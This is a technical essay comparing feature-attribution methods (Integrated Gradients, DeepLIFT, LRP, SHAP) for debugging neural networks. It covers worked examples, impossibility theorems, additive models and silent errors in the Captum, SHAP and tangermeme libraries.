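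Anders and colleagues give an example program for VGG-16 that is only about ten lines long. The user chooses a canonizer and a composite, sets the pixel range and passes in an image. The example uses an untrained network and random numbers as the image, so it shows a novice how to call the library but doesn't give her a picture to compare with her own.

### Two networks with the same function

Batch normalization is a special case of the wider problem that Implementation Invariance is meant to rule out. These are the two equivalent networks that Sundararajan and colleagues used against DeepLIFT and LRP:

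f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

If x₁ is at least 1, both networks compute ReLU(x₁ − 1 − ReLU(x₂)). If x₁ is less than 1, both give 0. So they agree on every input and differ only in whether they subtract 1 before or after the first ReLU.

When the input changes from a baseline of (0, 0) to (3, 1), the output of both f and g rises from 0 to 1. In f, the outer ReLU's input goes from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 0.5. The inner multipliers are both 1. DeepLIFT therefore gives x₁ an attribution of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and x₂ an attribution of −0.5. In g, the outer ReLU's input goes from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1. The input of the inner ReLU for x₁ goes from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 2/3. DeepLIFT therefore gives x₁ an attribution of 3 × 2/3 = 2 and x₂ an attribution of −1.

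Integrated Gradients averages the slopes along the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1). The output is flat for the first half and has slopes of 1 and −1 for the second, so the attributions are 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

| Method | Attributions for f | Attributions for g |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated Gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP, biases receive no relevance | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
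| LRP, biases receive a share | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

Whether the objection to LRP holds depends on the version. If biases receive a share of the relevance, as in the formula above, LRP equals gradient times input on these networks and gives both the same attributions. But the relevances of the two features then sum to 2 instead of 1, because a bias receives the remaining −1. Guided backpropagation also gives both networks the same attributions, although it ignores x₂.

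Merging layers would not help with this example, because a ReLU separates the linear steps in both networks. A completeness check would not help either, since each set of DeepLIFT attributions adds up to 1.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, built a much worse case than the difference between 1.5 and 2. They arranged four photographs in a grid and gave each its own classifier, which had no connection to the other three photographs. They then added a layer with two extra units for one of the classifiers. Both units summed the activity from the other three photographs, but with opposite signs, so they cancelled out and the classifier's output did not change. The positive-only version of LRP ignored the negative unit, so it moved nearly all the relevance to photographs that could not affect the output.

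Rao and colleagues designed this network, and ordinary training may never produce one so extreme. Still, it shows that the positive-only rule does not by itself prevent the worst kind of false alarm, where the heat map highlights something the model cannot be using.

### Whether internal structure is evidence

Defenders can reply that an explanation should include how a network reaches its answer. According to Pahde and colleagues, these methods take a message-passing view of a prediction, so the network's structure affects the result by design. On this view, requiring Implementation Invariance discards useful information.

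The best support for methods that modify the backward pass comes from work on hidden layers. LRP assigns relevance to every hidden unit on its way to the input. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) uses these intermediate values to split one heat map into several. Each new map comes from letting relevance flow through only one channel, a group of hidden units that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image. The images for which a channel was most relevant indicate what it represents. In one example, a channel that seems to represent fur contributes more to the prediction "dog" than one that seems to represent eyes. An ordinary heat map adds these contributions together, so it shows where the important pixels are but not what the network recognized there.

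This could help with debugging. A heat map that is bright on the corner of an X-ray might reflect the hospital tag, the edge of the film or the patient's shoulder, and the reference images might show which. Achtibat and colleagues also search for channels that respond to spurious signals and switch those channels off to see how the prediction changes. This directly tests whether the prediction depends on those signals, and it requires information about the particular network.

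But the reply conflates whether a model has a fault with how to repair it. If two networks give the same output for every input, they rely on the hospital tag to the same extent and will fail on the same patients. An engineer who wants to know whether the tag affects the diagnosis therefore has no reason to want different answers for them. She does need different answers to know which channel to switch off, because the two networks may not have the same channels. Internal structure is therefore legitimate evidence about how to repair a model, but much weaker evidence about whether it has a fault.

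Even for repairs, she may not need a modified backward pass. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) also divides heat maps by what a hidden layer represents. It splits the evidence for "basketball" into the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. The technique works with LRP, but also with Integrated Gradients, which can attribute an output to hidden units as well as to pixels.

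Canonization is also hard to reconcile with the defence. If every detail of a network's structure were informative, nobody would want to remove batch normalization before computing the explanation. Defenders can reasonably reply that splitting one linear step into two is an accident of how people write networks, while other differences are real. But then someone has to decide which differences are accidents, and in the example above it is hard to see why subtracting 1 before the ReLU rather than after it should count as a real difference.

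### How LRP performs in comparisons

These objections would matter less if LRP reliably gave better explanations in practice. Many of its favourable evaluations come from the researchers who developed it, so the comparison by Rao and colleagues is especially valuable. They made 2 × 2 grids from ImageNet photographs of four different classes, each of which the network had classified with at least 99% confidence when shown alone. For each class, they measured what fraction of the positive attribution fell on the right photograph. A perfect map scores 1, and an even spread over the grid scores 0.25. They computed 2,000 attributions per method on each of several networks, including VGG-19 and ResNet-152.

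LRP scored highly when attributions were computed for either pixels or hidden layers, and it was the best method overall. For pixels, Integrated Gradients and the other methods that work backwards from the output did poorly, with positive attributions nearly as likely to fall on the wrong photographs as on the right one. This is a serious problem if novices are expected to read those maps.

Three further results make LRP's lead less impressive. First, the lead depended on γ. LRP also did badly at the pixels with values up to 0.01, but did well with 0.25. Second, Integrated Gradients did well when applied to the last convolutional layer. Rao and colleagues think that the successful LRP settings work by carrying the signs found at that layer down to the pixels and ignoring negative contributions on the way. If so, the maps look clean partly because they leave out some of what the network computed.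 Third, blurring the Integrated Gradients maps greatly improved their scores and took almost no extra computation.

The grid test also has a flaw, as Rao and colleagues point out. A network may find evidence for one breed of dog in a photograph of another, and a faithful map would then highlight both photographs. When they disconnected the photographs to prevent this, Integrated Gradients and LRP both placed almost all their attribution correctly. So the noisy maps were largely right about which photographs could matter, but the test could not show which method was right about the pixels within a photograph.

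Pahde and colleagues tested how much canonization matters, using 50 ImageNet classes with up to 640 images each. They blurred regions of each image, starting with the most relevant, and averaged the fall in the class score. A larger average fall is better. The table gives results for two standard sets of LRP rules. The ε+ set uses the basic rule in fully connected layers and the positive-only rule in convolutional layers. The α2β1 set doubles the positive contributions and subtracts the negative ones.

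| Network | ε+, original | ε+, canonized | α2β1, original | α2β1, canonized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

A user who forgot to canonize a ResNet-18 would get no worse a result on this measure. With a DenseNet, the result would be considerably worse, and the ε+ maps would also be more than three times as sensitive to small changes in the image. Canonizing an EfficientNet made the result worse with the α2β1 rules, and Pahde and colleagues conclude that those rules suit EfficientNets poorly. Canonization doesn't affect ordinary gradients, Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation, so their users can skip it.

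A long-standing objection to tests of this kind is that blurring makes images unnatural. Pahde and colleagues also used CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes paired with questions, with masks marking the objects needed to answer them. On complex questions, LRP's top-ranked pixels covered 54% of the mask without canonization and 63% with it. On simple questions, they covered 70% either way. These scores are decent, but the masks mark the objects a network should use, and a faulty network might use other parts of the image.

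They then searched for the best γ on a VGG-13, testing six values for each of four groups of layers, with and without canonization, for a total of 2,592 combinations. The best setting depended on whether they measured faithfulness, the concentration of the map or its overlap with the object. This flexibility helps an expert who knows what she wants from a map, but a practitioner without that expertise has no obvious reason to prefer one setting over another.

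### Language models

Most of this evidence concerns image classifiers, which mainly add and threshold values. Networks that multiply computed values together cause more trouble. Ancona and colleagues give the example ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂). Moving from a baseline of (0, 0) to an input of (3, 1) raises the output by 2, but the Rescale rule, applied as a modified gradient, attributes 2 to each feature, for a total of 4. They found that DeepLIFT also failed on an LSTM, an older type of language network that contains such products.

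Transformers, the networks behind current language models, multiply computed values in every attention layer, where the model combines information from different words. LRP therefore needs new rules for them. AttnLRP, a 2024 version for transformers, adds a rule for softmax, the function that sets the attention weights. It also splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. In the example above, each factor would receive 1, which restores the correct total. The equal split is a sensible convention, but it is one more choice practitioners have to take on trust.

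Attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, depart further from the original network. The researchers train a replacement model to imitate some of a language model's layers with units that are easier to interpret. For a given prompt, they fix the attention weights at the original model's values, so the units contribute to one another linearly. They then trace these contributions from the words of the prompt to the answer. Error terms represent whatever the replacement model doesn't reproduce.

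This takes the message-passing view to its conclusion, since the graph is meant to describe the route to the answer. But the graph may describe the replacement model's route rather than the original's, so the researchers test their conclusions by changing values inside the original model. They said the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. For a practitioner, the replacement model is another possible source of error in an explanation, and training one is far beyond her ability.

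### Whether libraries solve the problem

A practitioner may not have to train or write anything. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, lets visitors generate attribution graphs for some open models in a browser. The Zennit library assigns the LRP rules, attaches the hooks and removes them afterwards. Anders and colleagues argue that people rarely use LRP to its full potential partly because complete, ready-made implementations were lacking. For example, they criticize Captum for requiring a lot of work to reach the recommended LRP settings. They are promoting their own library, Zennit, but Rao and colleagues also used existing packages, with Zennit for LRP and Captum for Integrated Gradients.

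This weakens the 2017 argument considerably. Few novices write the loop for Integrated Gradients themselves, so it matters less that the loop is short. If both methods take a few lines to use, the number of hooks behind those lines is no reason to avoid LRP.

People trust compilers, however, because compilers work on any valid program and usually report an error when they fail. LRP libraries do not offer the same assurance. Zennit supplies canonizers for popular networks such as VGG-16 and ResNet, but a new architecture may need new mathematics, as DenseNet did. Pahde and colleagues obtained maps from every network without canonizing it, so the program can still run when that step is missing. Integrated Gradients has fewer parts that depend on the architecture, although a later section describes documented library errors that affect both kinds of method.

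Ready-made software does reduce the work of debugging. Anders and colleagues provide two companion programs that group thousands of heat maps by similarity and display the groups, so a developer can notice that many images of one class have the same odd bright spot. They credit this software with helping them find systematic biases in networks trained on ImageNet. The grouping program accepts attributions from any method, so it is equally useful to someone who prefers Integrated Gradients.

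The engineer with the knee X-rays is fairly well placed to use LRP, because her model is a ResNet-50 and Zennit has a canonizer for ResNets. If the hospital's supplier has altered the standard layers, she would need someone who understands LRP's rules to check whether the canonizer still applies.

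## The case against relying on post hoc explanations

Even if the engineer finds such a person and the LRP map is correct, or she uses Integrated Gradients and the completeness check passes, sceptics argue that she shouldn't rely on the map. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) gives the broadest version of the objection, which is that these explanations approximate what a system outputs rather than how it reasons, and that they come from a separate mechanism with "no formal connection to the original model". Some critics quoted in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) call post hoc explanations "fool's gold".

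The objection that post hoc explanations have no formal connection to the network fits LIME, whose surrogate is a separate model that may rely on different features. It does not fit Integrated Gradients, which averages the network's own gradients and produces scores that add up to a change in the network's output. Stronger objections concern what anyone can conclude from the scores, even when they are correct. The choice of method also matters a great deal. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

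### Equal scores for opposite behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) makes the best-known formal argument. It shows that attribution methods satisfying Completeness and Linearity can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves, provided the class of possible models is moderately rich. Neural networks easily meet that condition. The two axioms are among those that earlier counted in favour of Integrated Gradients, and SHAP satisfies them too. The result covers inferring behaviour near a given input, detecting spurious features, and advising people on how to change a decision.

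Two models with a single feature show how this can happen:

f(x) = x

g(x) = min(2x, 3 − 2x)

With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, both outputs rise from 0 to 1. Completeness requires attributing the whole rise to the only feature, x, so every complete method gives x a score of 1 in both models. But if x increases to 1.1, f rises to 1.1 and g falls to 0.8. A developer who takes the positive score to mean that increasing x raises the output would therefore be wrong about g.

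No rule for interpreting the scores can distinguish f from g, because their scores are identical. A rule that labels g "falling" 80% of the time also labels f "falling" 80% of the time, so it is no more accurate than guessing at random with those odds.

The same problem affects the hospital tag. Let x₁ be visible joint damage and x₂ the tag, each equal to 1 in the engineer's X-ray and 0 in the baseline. The three models below treat the two features symmetrically and output 1 for the X-ray and 0 for the baseline, so any method that satisfies Completeness and Symmetry gives each feature 0.5.

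| Model | Score for the tag | Output for damage without the tag | Output for the tag without damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (x₁ + x₂) / 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ · x₂ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ + x₂ − x₁ · x₂ | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The second model misses every sick patient without a tag, and the third diagnoses arthritis in healthy patients with one. The score correctly flags the tag in all three cases, but she can't tell from it which patients are at risk. The earlier example of min(x₁, x₂) was worse, because Integrated Gradients assigned zero attribution to a feature that mattered.

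The theorem shows that Completeness and Linearity allow a user to infer little. Sarpong and Commey misread it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both properties. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation are not complete, so the theorem does not apply to them, but that is not evidence that they work.

### How far the theorem reaches

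The theorem shows that scores can fail, but not how often they do. A rich class of models contains pairs like f and g, but training may rarely produce them.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show when the scores are more informative. Consider any method that satisfies Completeness and Linearity and gives zero to features the model ignores. For a smooth model, its attributions equal slope times distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the attributions also change only gradually as the model changes, the size of the remainder is at most

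L · d · M / 2

where d is the number of features, M is the model's greatest curvature, and L measures how strongly the attributions respond to changes in the model. A linear model has no curvature, so the remainder vanishes and the scores reveal the slopes exactly. For a nearly linear credit model with ten features, they may be a good guide.

This gives little reassurance for images. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so even slight curvature allows a large remainder. A ReLU has no finite curvature at its kink. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend their argument to ReLU networks by smoothing the kinks, but M grows as the smoothed network gets closer to the original.

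Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They ask whether an explanation narrows down what the model could be:

1. Start with all the functions that the model might be.
2. Keep those that give the same prediction for the input in question.
3. Of these, keep those that also have the same explanation.
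4. Call the explanation informative if the last set is less complex than the one before it.

The complexity of a set of functions is measured by how well it can fit random labels. If the model is known to be linear, only one function matches its prediction and gradient at a given point, so the gradient is highly informative. If the model could be any differentiable function, the user learns almost nothing from the gradient, because a tiny bend near the input can give a function any slope there without changing it elsewhere. SHAP scores are uninformative for decision trees in general, but informative for shallow ones.

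Günther and colleagues conclude that explaining arbitrarily complex functions one input at a time is "doomed to fail". Deployed networks are not arbitrary differentiable functions, because training favours some functions over others, but how far this narrows the possibilities is unknown. Their results suggest it would help if a developer could guarantee that the model's slopes and curvature are small, or show that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input. A practitioner without implementation expertise can rarely do either, so she would have to ask the supplier.

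Bilodeau and colleagues propose a more practical remedy, which *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) overlooks when it describes their results as only negative. A developer should state exactly what she wants to know, then run the model repeatedly on relevant inputs. The engineer might ask whether any change to the tag's pixels moves the predicted risk by more than five percentage points. She needs no gradients, hooks or baseline for this, and the answer describes the model's actual behaviour. But the number of runs can grow quickly with the number of pixels, because she may have to try many combinations of changes.

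That may be practical for one suspicious mark, but nobody could test every group of pixels in an X-ray. The remedy therefore doesn't help her find something to suspect, which is why she wanted an attribution method. The theorem doesn't rule out attributions being useful for this. They could point to the right place more often than chance in the networks people actually train, even though they fail for others that a mathematician can construct.

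### Whether Shapley scores answer the user's question

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, object that the scores do not answer the questions people bring to them. One of their examples is a model with a single feature:

f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)²

Across the population, x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of (x − 1)² is then 2, so the average output is 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2. Because there is only one feature, its Shapley value is the whole difference between this output and the average, which is 2.

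Suppose this person wants a higher output. Her x is above average and its score is large and positive, so she might try to increase x. But the curve peaks at x = 1, and moving to x = 2 would reduce her output to 1. The score correctly explains why she got 2 rather than the average of 0, but she wanted to know how to get more than 2. Kumar and colleagues add that the average output may not match any possible case, so even the comparison with the average can be odd.

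The scores also depend on which features the developer chooses to list. Kumar and colleagues prove this with formulas for a duplicated feature, and a simple example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model multiplies two unrelated features, A and B, each with an average of zero. An applicant has a value of 1 for both, so the output is 1. Knowing only one of the values leaves the expected output at 0, so each feature's Shapley value is 1/2.

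If C, an exact copy of B, is added to the list, the three features have six possible orders. In each order, the credit goes to whichever feature completes the pair, which is A in four orders, B in one and C in one, so the scores become 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. No prediction has changed, but A now looks four times as important as B. If B were race and C a postcode that matched it perfectly, two auditors could give quite different accounts of how much race matters. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by independent researchers, make the related claim that the ranking of two collinear features is effectively random. They propose averaging SHAP scores over an ensemble.

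The duplicate causes this problem when the method infers missing features from the known ones. In practice, KernelSHAP fills in missing features without regard to the known values, so it gives no credit to a feature the model ignores. But it then runs the model on unrealistic cases, such as a person whose race and postcode no longer match. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who exploited this by building models that discriminated against real people but showed no bias on the artificial cases.

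Defenders can reply that a score doesn't have to answer the final question. Kumar and colleagues list what data scientists might want to know, including whether a feature was corrupted during processing and whether the model relies on spurious correlations. They accept that Shapley values might help guide an investigation of these questions, but doubt that the values answer any of them directly. The engineer could treat a high score for the tag as a reason to cover the tag and run the model again. This is a sensible way to use attributions if they lead her to the right place often enough to be worth the time, but we can't determine from the mathematics how often they do.

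### Models that need no separate explanation

Another response is to avoid the problem by using a model that people can read. In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called for an end to post hoc explanations in high-stakes decisions because they can be "misleading and often wrong" (quoted by Günther and colleagues). In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), Rudin and David Carlson give two reasons that matter for debugging. The first is that an explanation can't be completely faithful, because it would then make the same predictions as the original model and nobody would need the original. The second is that a developer with both a model and an explanation has two things to troubleshoot.

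The first reason counts against surrogate models but not against attribution in general, because a list of contributions to one prediction could be perfectly accurate without replacing the model. The second reason applies to every method in this report.

A generalized additive model shows what the alternative looks like. It has the form

F(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

where b is a constant and each fᵢ is a curve that training fits to one feature. The curves can bend, so the model is more flexible than a linear one, but a user can still plot each of them. Suppose such a model predicts arthritis from age, weight and hospital. Its hospital plot might show that it adds 1.2 to the score of every patient from one site. The engineer would see the fault for all patients at once, without choosing a baseline or checking a sum.

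The earlier functions f and g are one-feature models of this kind. Attribution gives both a score of 1, whereas a plot shows that one is rising at the input and the other is falling. Taimeskhanov and Garreau's results also imply that, on any additive model, every method of the type they study gives feature i a score of exactly fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ), where x′ᵢ is its baseline value. The methods therefore agree and are correct on additive models, but users of those models could have read the plots instead.

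People can still misjudge a model when its explanation is easy to read, however. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) asked 796 online workers to pick the more accurate of two models that predicted Airbnb prices. Some saw the feature weights of simple regression models, others saw SHAP scores for a more complex model, and a control group saw random numbers in the same format. With 19 features, all the groups were close to chance, scoring between 49.5% and 55.1%. With eight more features, SHAP users reached 69.5%, but the control group reached 60.2%, and users of ridge regression, one of the two simple models, scored only 46.7%. Dinu and colleagues suspect that the control group simply chose the model with the lower displayed error. This is weak evidence for either side, since choosing between two price models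 is not the same as finding a fault in one.

The more serious objection is that additive models don't suit images or language. An additive model of an X-ray would have one curve for each pixel. A single pixel's brightness means little, because the knee and the tag can appear in different positions. Likewise, a word's meaning depends on the words around it. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) argues that models of sensory data still need post hoc explainers, as do older systems that nobody can rebuild. The engineer has an image model that someone else finished, so both reasons apply to her. Doctors could measure features such as the gap between the bones and fit an additive model to those, but this takes skilled labour and may discard useful information.

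Researchers are trying to make networks for such data more readable. *Sum-of-Parts* proposes networks that learn groups of features and attribute their own predictions to those groups. It supports this design partly with an impossibility result showing that ordinary attribution fails even for simple functions with one group of correlated features. But in June 2026, *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, which favours a more transparent design, still described post hoc explanation as the dominant approach. Rudin's advice is therefore easiest to follow for tables of meaningful features, such as credit records. For most image and language tasks, someone who follows it may have to reject the model without a comparable replacement.

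### What each view predicts about a non-expert

If Sundararajan and colleagues are right that even a novice can apply Integrated Gradients, a practitioner's lack of expertise should make little difference. She should get the same attributions as a specialist and notice from the completeness gap when those attributions are wrong. She should also find a fault planted in a model about as often as a specialist using the same tool.

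If the case for instrumented methods is right, a practitioner without implementation expertise should find more faults with LRP than with Integrated Gradients, because LRP's maps are cleaner and lose less evidence in noise. But this advantage should depend on whether the library supports her network. On a new architecture that needs different LRP rules, her results should get worse, while a specialist's should not.

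If the sceptics are right, a practitioner without implementation expertise will often fail to debug a model from its explanations, even when the explanation software works correctly. In the strongest version of their case, she does no better with real attributions than with random ones in the same style, and she reports faults in sound models as often as in faulty ones. A specialist looking at the same attribution maps should have similar trouble. Both should do better if they can test a specific suspicion directly on the model, or if the model itself is readable.

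## Whether the user would notice a wrong computation

A practitioner who can't read an attribution method's code can still check the completeness gap to see whether the calculation went wrong, but only if the library computes the gap correctly and shows it to her. The fullest documented example of both conditions failing is in tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*. Tangermeme is a library for analysing models of DNA. Its developer compared it with Captum on DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT's attributions over several baselines. The developer has an interest in the result, but the page includes the code and its output.

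### A layer missing from a list

DeepLIFT changes the backward pass only at nonlinear operations. Both libraries identify these by looking up each layer in an internal list. If a nonlinear layer is missing from the list, they treat it as linear and use its ordinary gradient.

Suppose a layer squares its input, which goes from 0 at the baseline to 2. The output rises from 0 to 4. DeepLIFT's ratio is 4/2 = 2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct total of 4. If the layer is missing from the list, the software instead multiplies the slope at the input, which is 4, by the same distance and attributes 8. The program doesn't crash, and 8 isn't obviously wrong.

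The model in the comparison, a BPNet, predicts where the protein GATA2 binds to DNA. It takes a sequence of 2,114 DNA letters and has two outputs. The count output is one number, the total binding signal on a log scale. The profile output is 1,000 numbers describing how the signal is spread over the region. Attribution methods usually explain one number at a time, so the developer used an extra layer that multiplies each of the 1,000 numbers by its softmax probability and adds up the products. Neither library had this layer on its list.

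The developer put AGATAAG, a pattern that GATA2 binds strongly, into the middle of a random sequence and used 20 shuffled copies of the sequence as baselines. For the profile output, the gaps ranged from 0.66 to 1.40, and tangermeme issued a warning that they were too high. After the developer registered the missing operation, 19 of the 20 gaps were about 0.0000001 or less, and the other was 0.0000007.

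Captum returned the same wrong attributions for the profile output, but gave no warning about the gap. It printed a message about attaching hooks, but it also printed that message when the attributions were correct. The developer then calculated the gaps from Captum's attributions and found that they were large.

On the count output, Captum had the opposite problem. Its attributions matched tangermeme's, but its built-in check returned gaps of about −2.3 to −3.8, while tangermeme's gaps were below 0.0000002. Captum's larger gaps came from a correction that genomics researchers apply because a position in DNA can hold only one letter. Corrected attributions no longer have to add up to the change in output, and Captum applied the correction before measuring the gap, whereas tangermeme measured the gap first. When the developer left out the correction, Captum's gaps also fell to about 0.0000002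 or less.

| Output | Attributions from both libraries | Gaps in tangermeme | What a Captum user saw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count | correct | below 0.0000002 | gaps of −2.3 to −3.8, if she used the correction and requested the gap |
| Profile, operation missing | wrong | 0.66 to 1.40, with a warning | no warning |
| Profile, operation registered | correct | 0.0000007 or less | no warning |

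A Captum user who relied on these signals would have rejected the correct attributions and accepted the wrong ones. She could have avoided the false alarm by reading the documentation in Captum's source code, which guarantees the gap only when the user supplies no custom function. But a practitioner who copied the correction from a colleague's notebook might not know that the correction is a custom function.

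### Wrong attributions can look right

The faulty map for the profile output highlighted the same DNA pattern as the corrected map, so it did not look like noise, but its scores were much too high. tangermeme's developer calls it a big misconception that sensible-looking attributions must be accurate.

In a second, more misleading example, the developer replaced the strong pattern with GATAA, a weaker version without the flanking letters. The faulty attributions still highlighted it, but the corrected ones did not, and the model's predicted profile showed at most a slight bump there. A biologist with only the faulty map would have thought the model predicted stronger binding than it did. In a medical image, the same kind of error could make a faint mark look important to the diagnosis.

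The error is also easier to notice than to repair. The developer first tried to register the whole added layer and got an error about mismatched sizes, because Tangermeme's standard rule needs as many outputs as inputs and this layer turned 1,000 numbers into one. The solution was to put the multiplication in a separate layer and register only that. The only way the developer found to register it in Captum was to edit a list deep inside the library's code. A practitioner without implementation expertise might be able to follow these steps but probably couldn't have worked them out herself.

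The evidence comes from one model and two test sequences, so it shows that silent errors happen but not how often. The developer believes that the lack of warnings has "almost certainly" led users to calculate attributions incorrectly, which is plausible but doesn't establish how many users were affected.

Captum's current code may handle this model better. It has rules for multiplication and softmax, the two operations in the added layer, even when a developer writes them as plain functions instead of layers. But neither its list of 12 layer types nor its newer rules include SiLU, the activation function in EfficientNet classifiers. SiLU multiplies x by the sigmoid of x. Its output rises by 1.76 as x goes from 0 to 2, but treating it as linear, with its slope at 2 of 1.09, would attribute 2.18. Captum still reports the gap only on request.

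### SHAP's additivity check

By default, the SHAP library's DeepExplainer, which computes DeepSHAP attributions, checks whether they sum to the model's output minus the average output over the baselines. In a copy of SHAP's older TensorFlow code, *deep_tf.py*, a difference of 0.01 or more stops the program. The error message lists two possible causes, a rounding error or an operation that the library does not fully support. It also includes a request to report the problem if the difference is significant compared with the scale of the model's outputs.

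This is much better than no warning, but a fixed threshold of 0.01 does not suit every model. A model that predicts house prices in dollars could fail the check over a one-cent rounding error. If a model predicts a disease risk of 0.004 for a patient and 0.001 at the baseline, attributions of zero for every feature would pass. Averaging over baselines can also hide errors, since a gap of 0.5 for one baseline cancels a gap of −0.5 for another. Tangermeme avoids this by checking each baseline separately.

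PyTorch users also went almost five years without the additivity check. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), DeepExplainer had preliminary PyTorch support in November 2018. The developers introduced the check a year later but did not add it to the PyTorch version until October 2023.

The current SHAP documentation lists the setting `check_additivity=True` but does not explain it. On issue trackers, developers share the workaround of setting it to `False`, sometimes with a warning that the values may then be inaccurate. This removes the error message but does not correct any wrong attributions. The safer advice in *skill scientific shap*, a set of instructions reposted online, is never to silence a failure before checking the input's shape, the preprocessing, the model version, the type of output and the order of the rows.

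Users have some reason to distrust the check. In 2019, SHAP's developers loosened a tolerance that was too tight, and in March 2025 they fixed another tolerance problem and a numerical overflow that made the check fail. A mismatch can also arise when the user compares numbers on different scales. DataRobot's *SHAP reference* gives the example of classifiers that convert a raw score into a probability. If the raw score rises from 0 to 2, correct attributions for it add up to 2, but the probability rises only from 0.50 to 0.88. A user who compared the sum with the rise in probability would find a gap of 1.62 although nothing was wrong.

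Other warnings are hard for a novice to interpret. In the forum post *Problem with Shap Deep Explainer in fastai model*, a user reports two warnings with the same wording, one for the unrecognized layer Flatten and one for the unrecognized layer AdaptiveMaxPool2d. Treating Flatten as linear does no harm because it only rearranges numbers. AdaptiveMaxPool2d keeps the largest value in each region, which is a nonlinear operation, so treating it as linear can produce wrong attributions. SHAP's developers added support for Flatten in October 2025.

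Some failures are obvious because the program stops with an error. In *Backward hook with shap.DeepExplainer on simple models with PyTorch*, a user describes trying DeepExplainer on a standard ResNet-50, the type of network our engineer has. The network's ReLU layers overwrite their inputs to save memory, which conflicts with the library's hooks, so PyTorch stopped with an error about incorrect gradients. The user remembered getting only a warning for this in the past. Another user had the same error with a GoogleNet and got a different one after trying to change the ReLU layers. The errors kept both users from getting the explanation they wanted, but also from being misled by a faulty heat map.

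SHAP's release notes are evidence that faults occur in a widely used library. In March 2025, for example, its developers corrected wrong values for tree models with missing data. But the notes don't list how many analyses each fault affected, so a practitioner can't use them to estimate how likely she is to encounter one.

### Mistakes with gradient-only methods

Integrated Gradients does not need a list of nonlinear operations, because the deep learning library can normally compute ordinary gradients even for custom layers. This avoids the error in the tangermeme example, but the result can still be wrong or misleading for other reasons.

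**Too few steps** usually leave a noticeable completeness gap, as in the earlier example with 4, 20 and 100 steps, but errors in different features can cancel. For F = x₁² − x₂², with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the exact attributions are 1 and −1. Four steps with the original paper's sum give 1.25 and −1.25. Both are 25% too large in magnitude, but they add up to 0, which is the change in output, so the gap is zero. It would be zero with any number of steps.

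Dropout switches off random units during training, and developers should disable it before they compute an explanation. Suppose a developer leaves it on for F = x₁ + x₂, where it removes each input half the time and doubles it otherwise. For an input of (1, 1), the output is randomly 0, 2 or 4. With many steps, Integrated Gradients gives each feature about 1, for a total of about 2. The check then finds a gap of about 2 in half of the runs and almost none in the other half. Adding steps doesn't help, but running the check several times would reveal the problem. tangermeme's *Tutorial A3* warns DeepLIFT users about the same mistake.

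If the engineer mixes up the class numbers, she might request attributions for the wrong class, "no arthritis" instead of "arthritis". Captum uses the requested class for both the attributions and the gap, so the check passes. If the model has only these two classes, their probabilities add up to 1, so every attribution has the wrong sign. A hospital tag that raises the predicted risk of arthritis by 0.3 would appear to lower it by 0.3. If her plotting code displays absolute values, as the TensorFlow tutorial's does, the maps for the two classes are identical.

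If a network was trained on pixel values from 0 to 1 but receives values from 0 to 255, Integrated Gradients correctly explains a prediction that the deployed system would never make. The check still passes because it uses the same wrong image. The ResNet-50 code in *Backward hook with shap.DeepExplainer on simple models with PyTorch* has a similar preprocessing problem because it omits the colour normalization used to train the weights, though the code is a shortened example and the user's full program may have included that step. SHAP's additivity check would not have detected the omission if the explanation had run.

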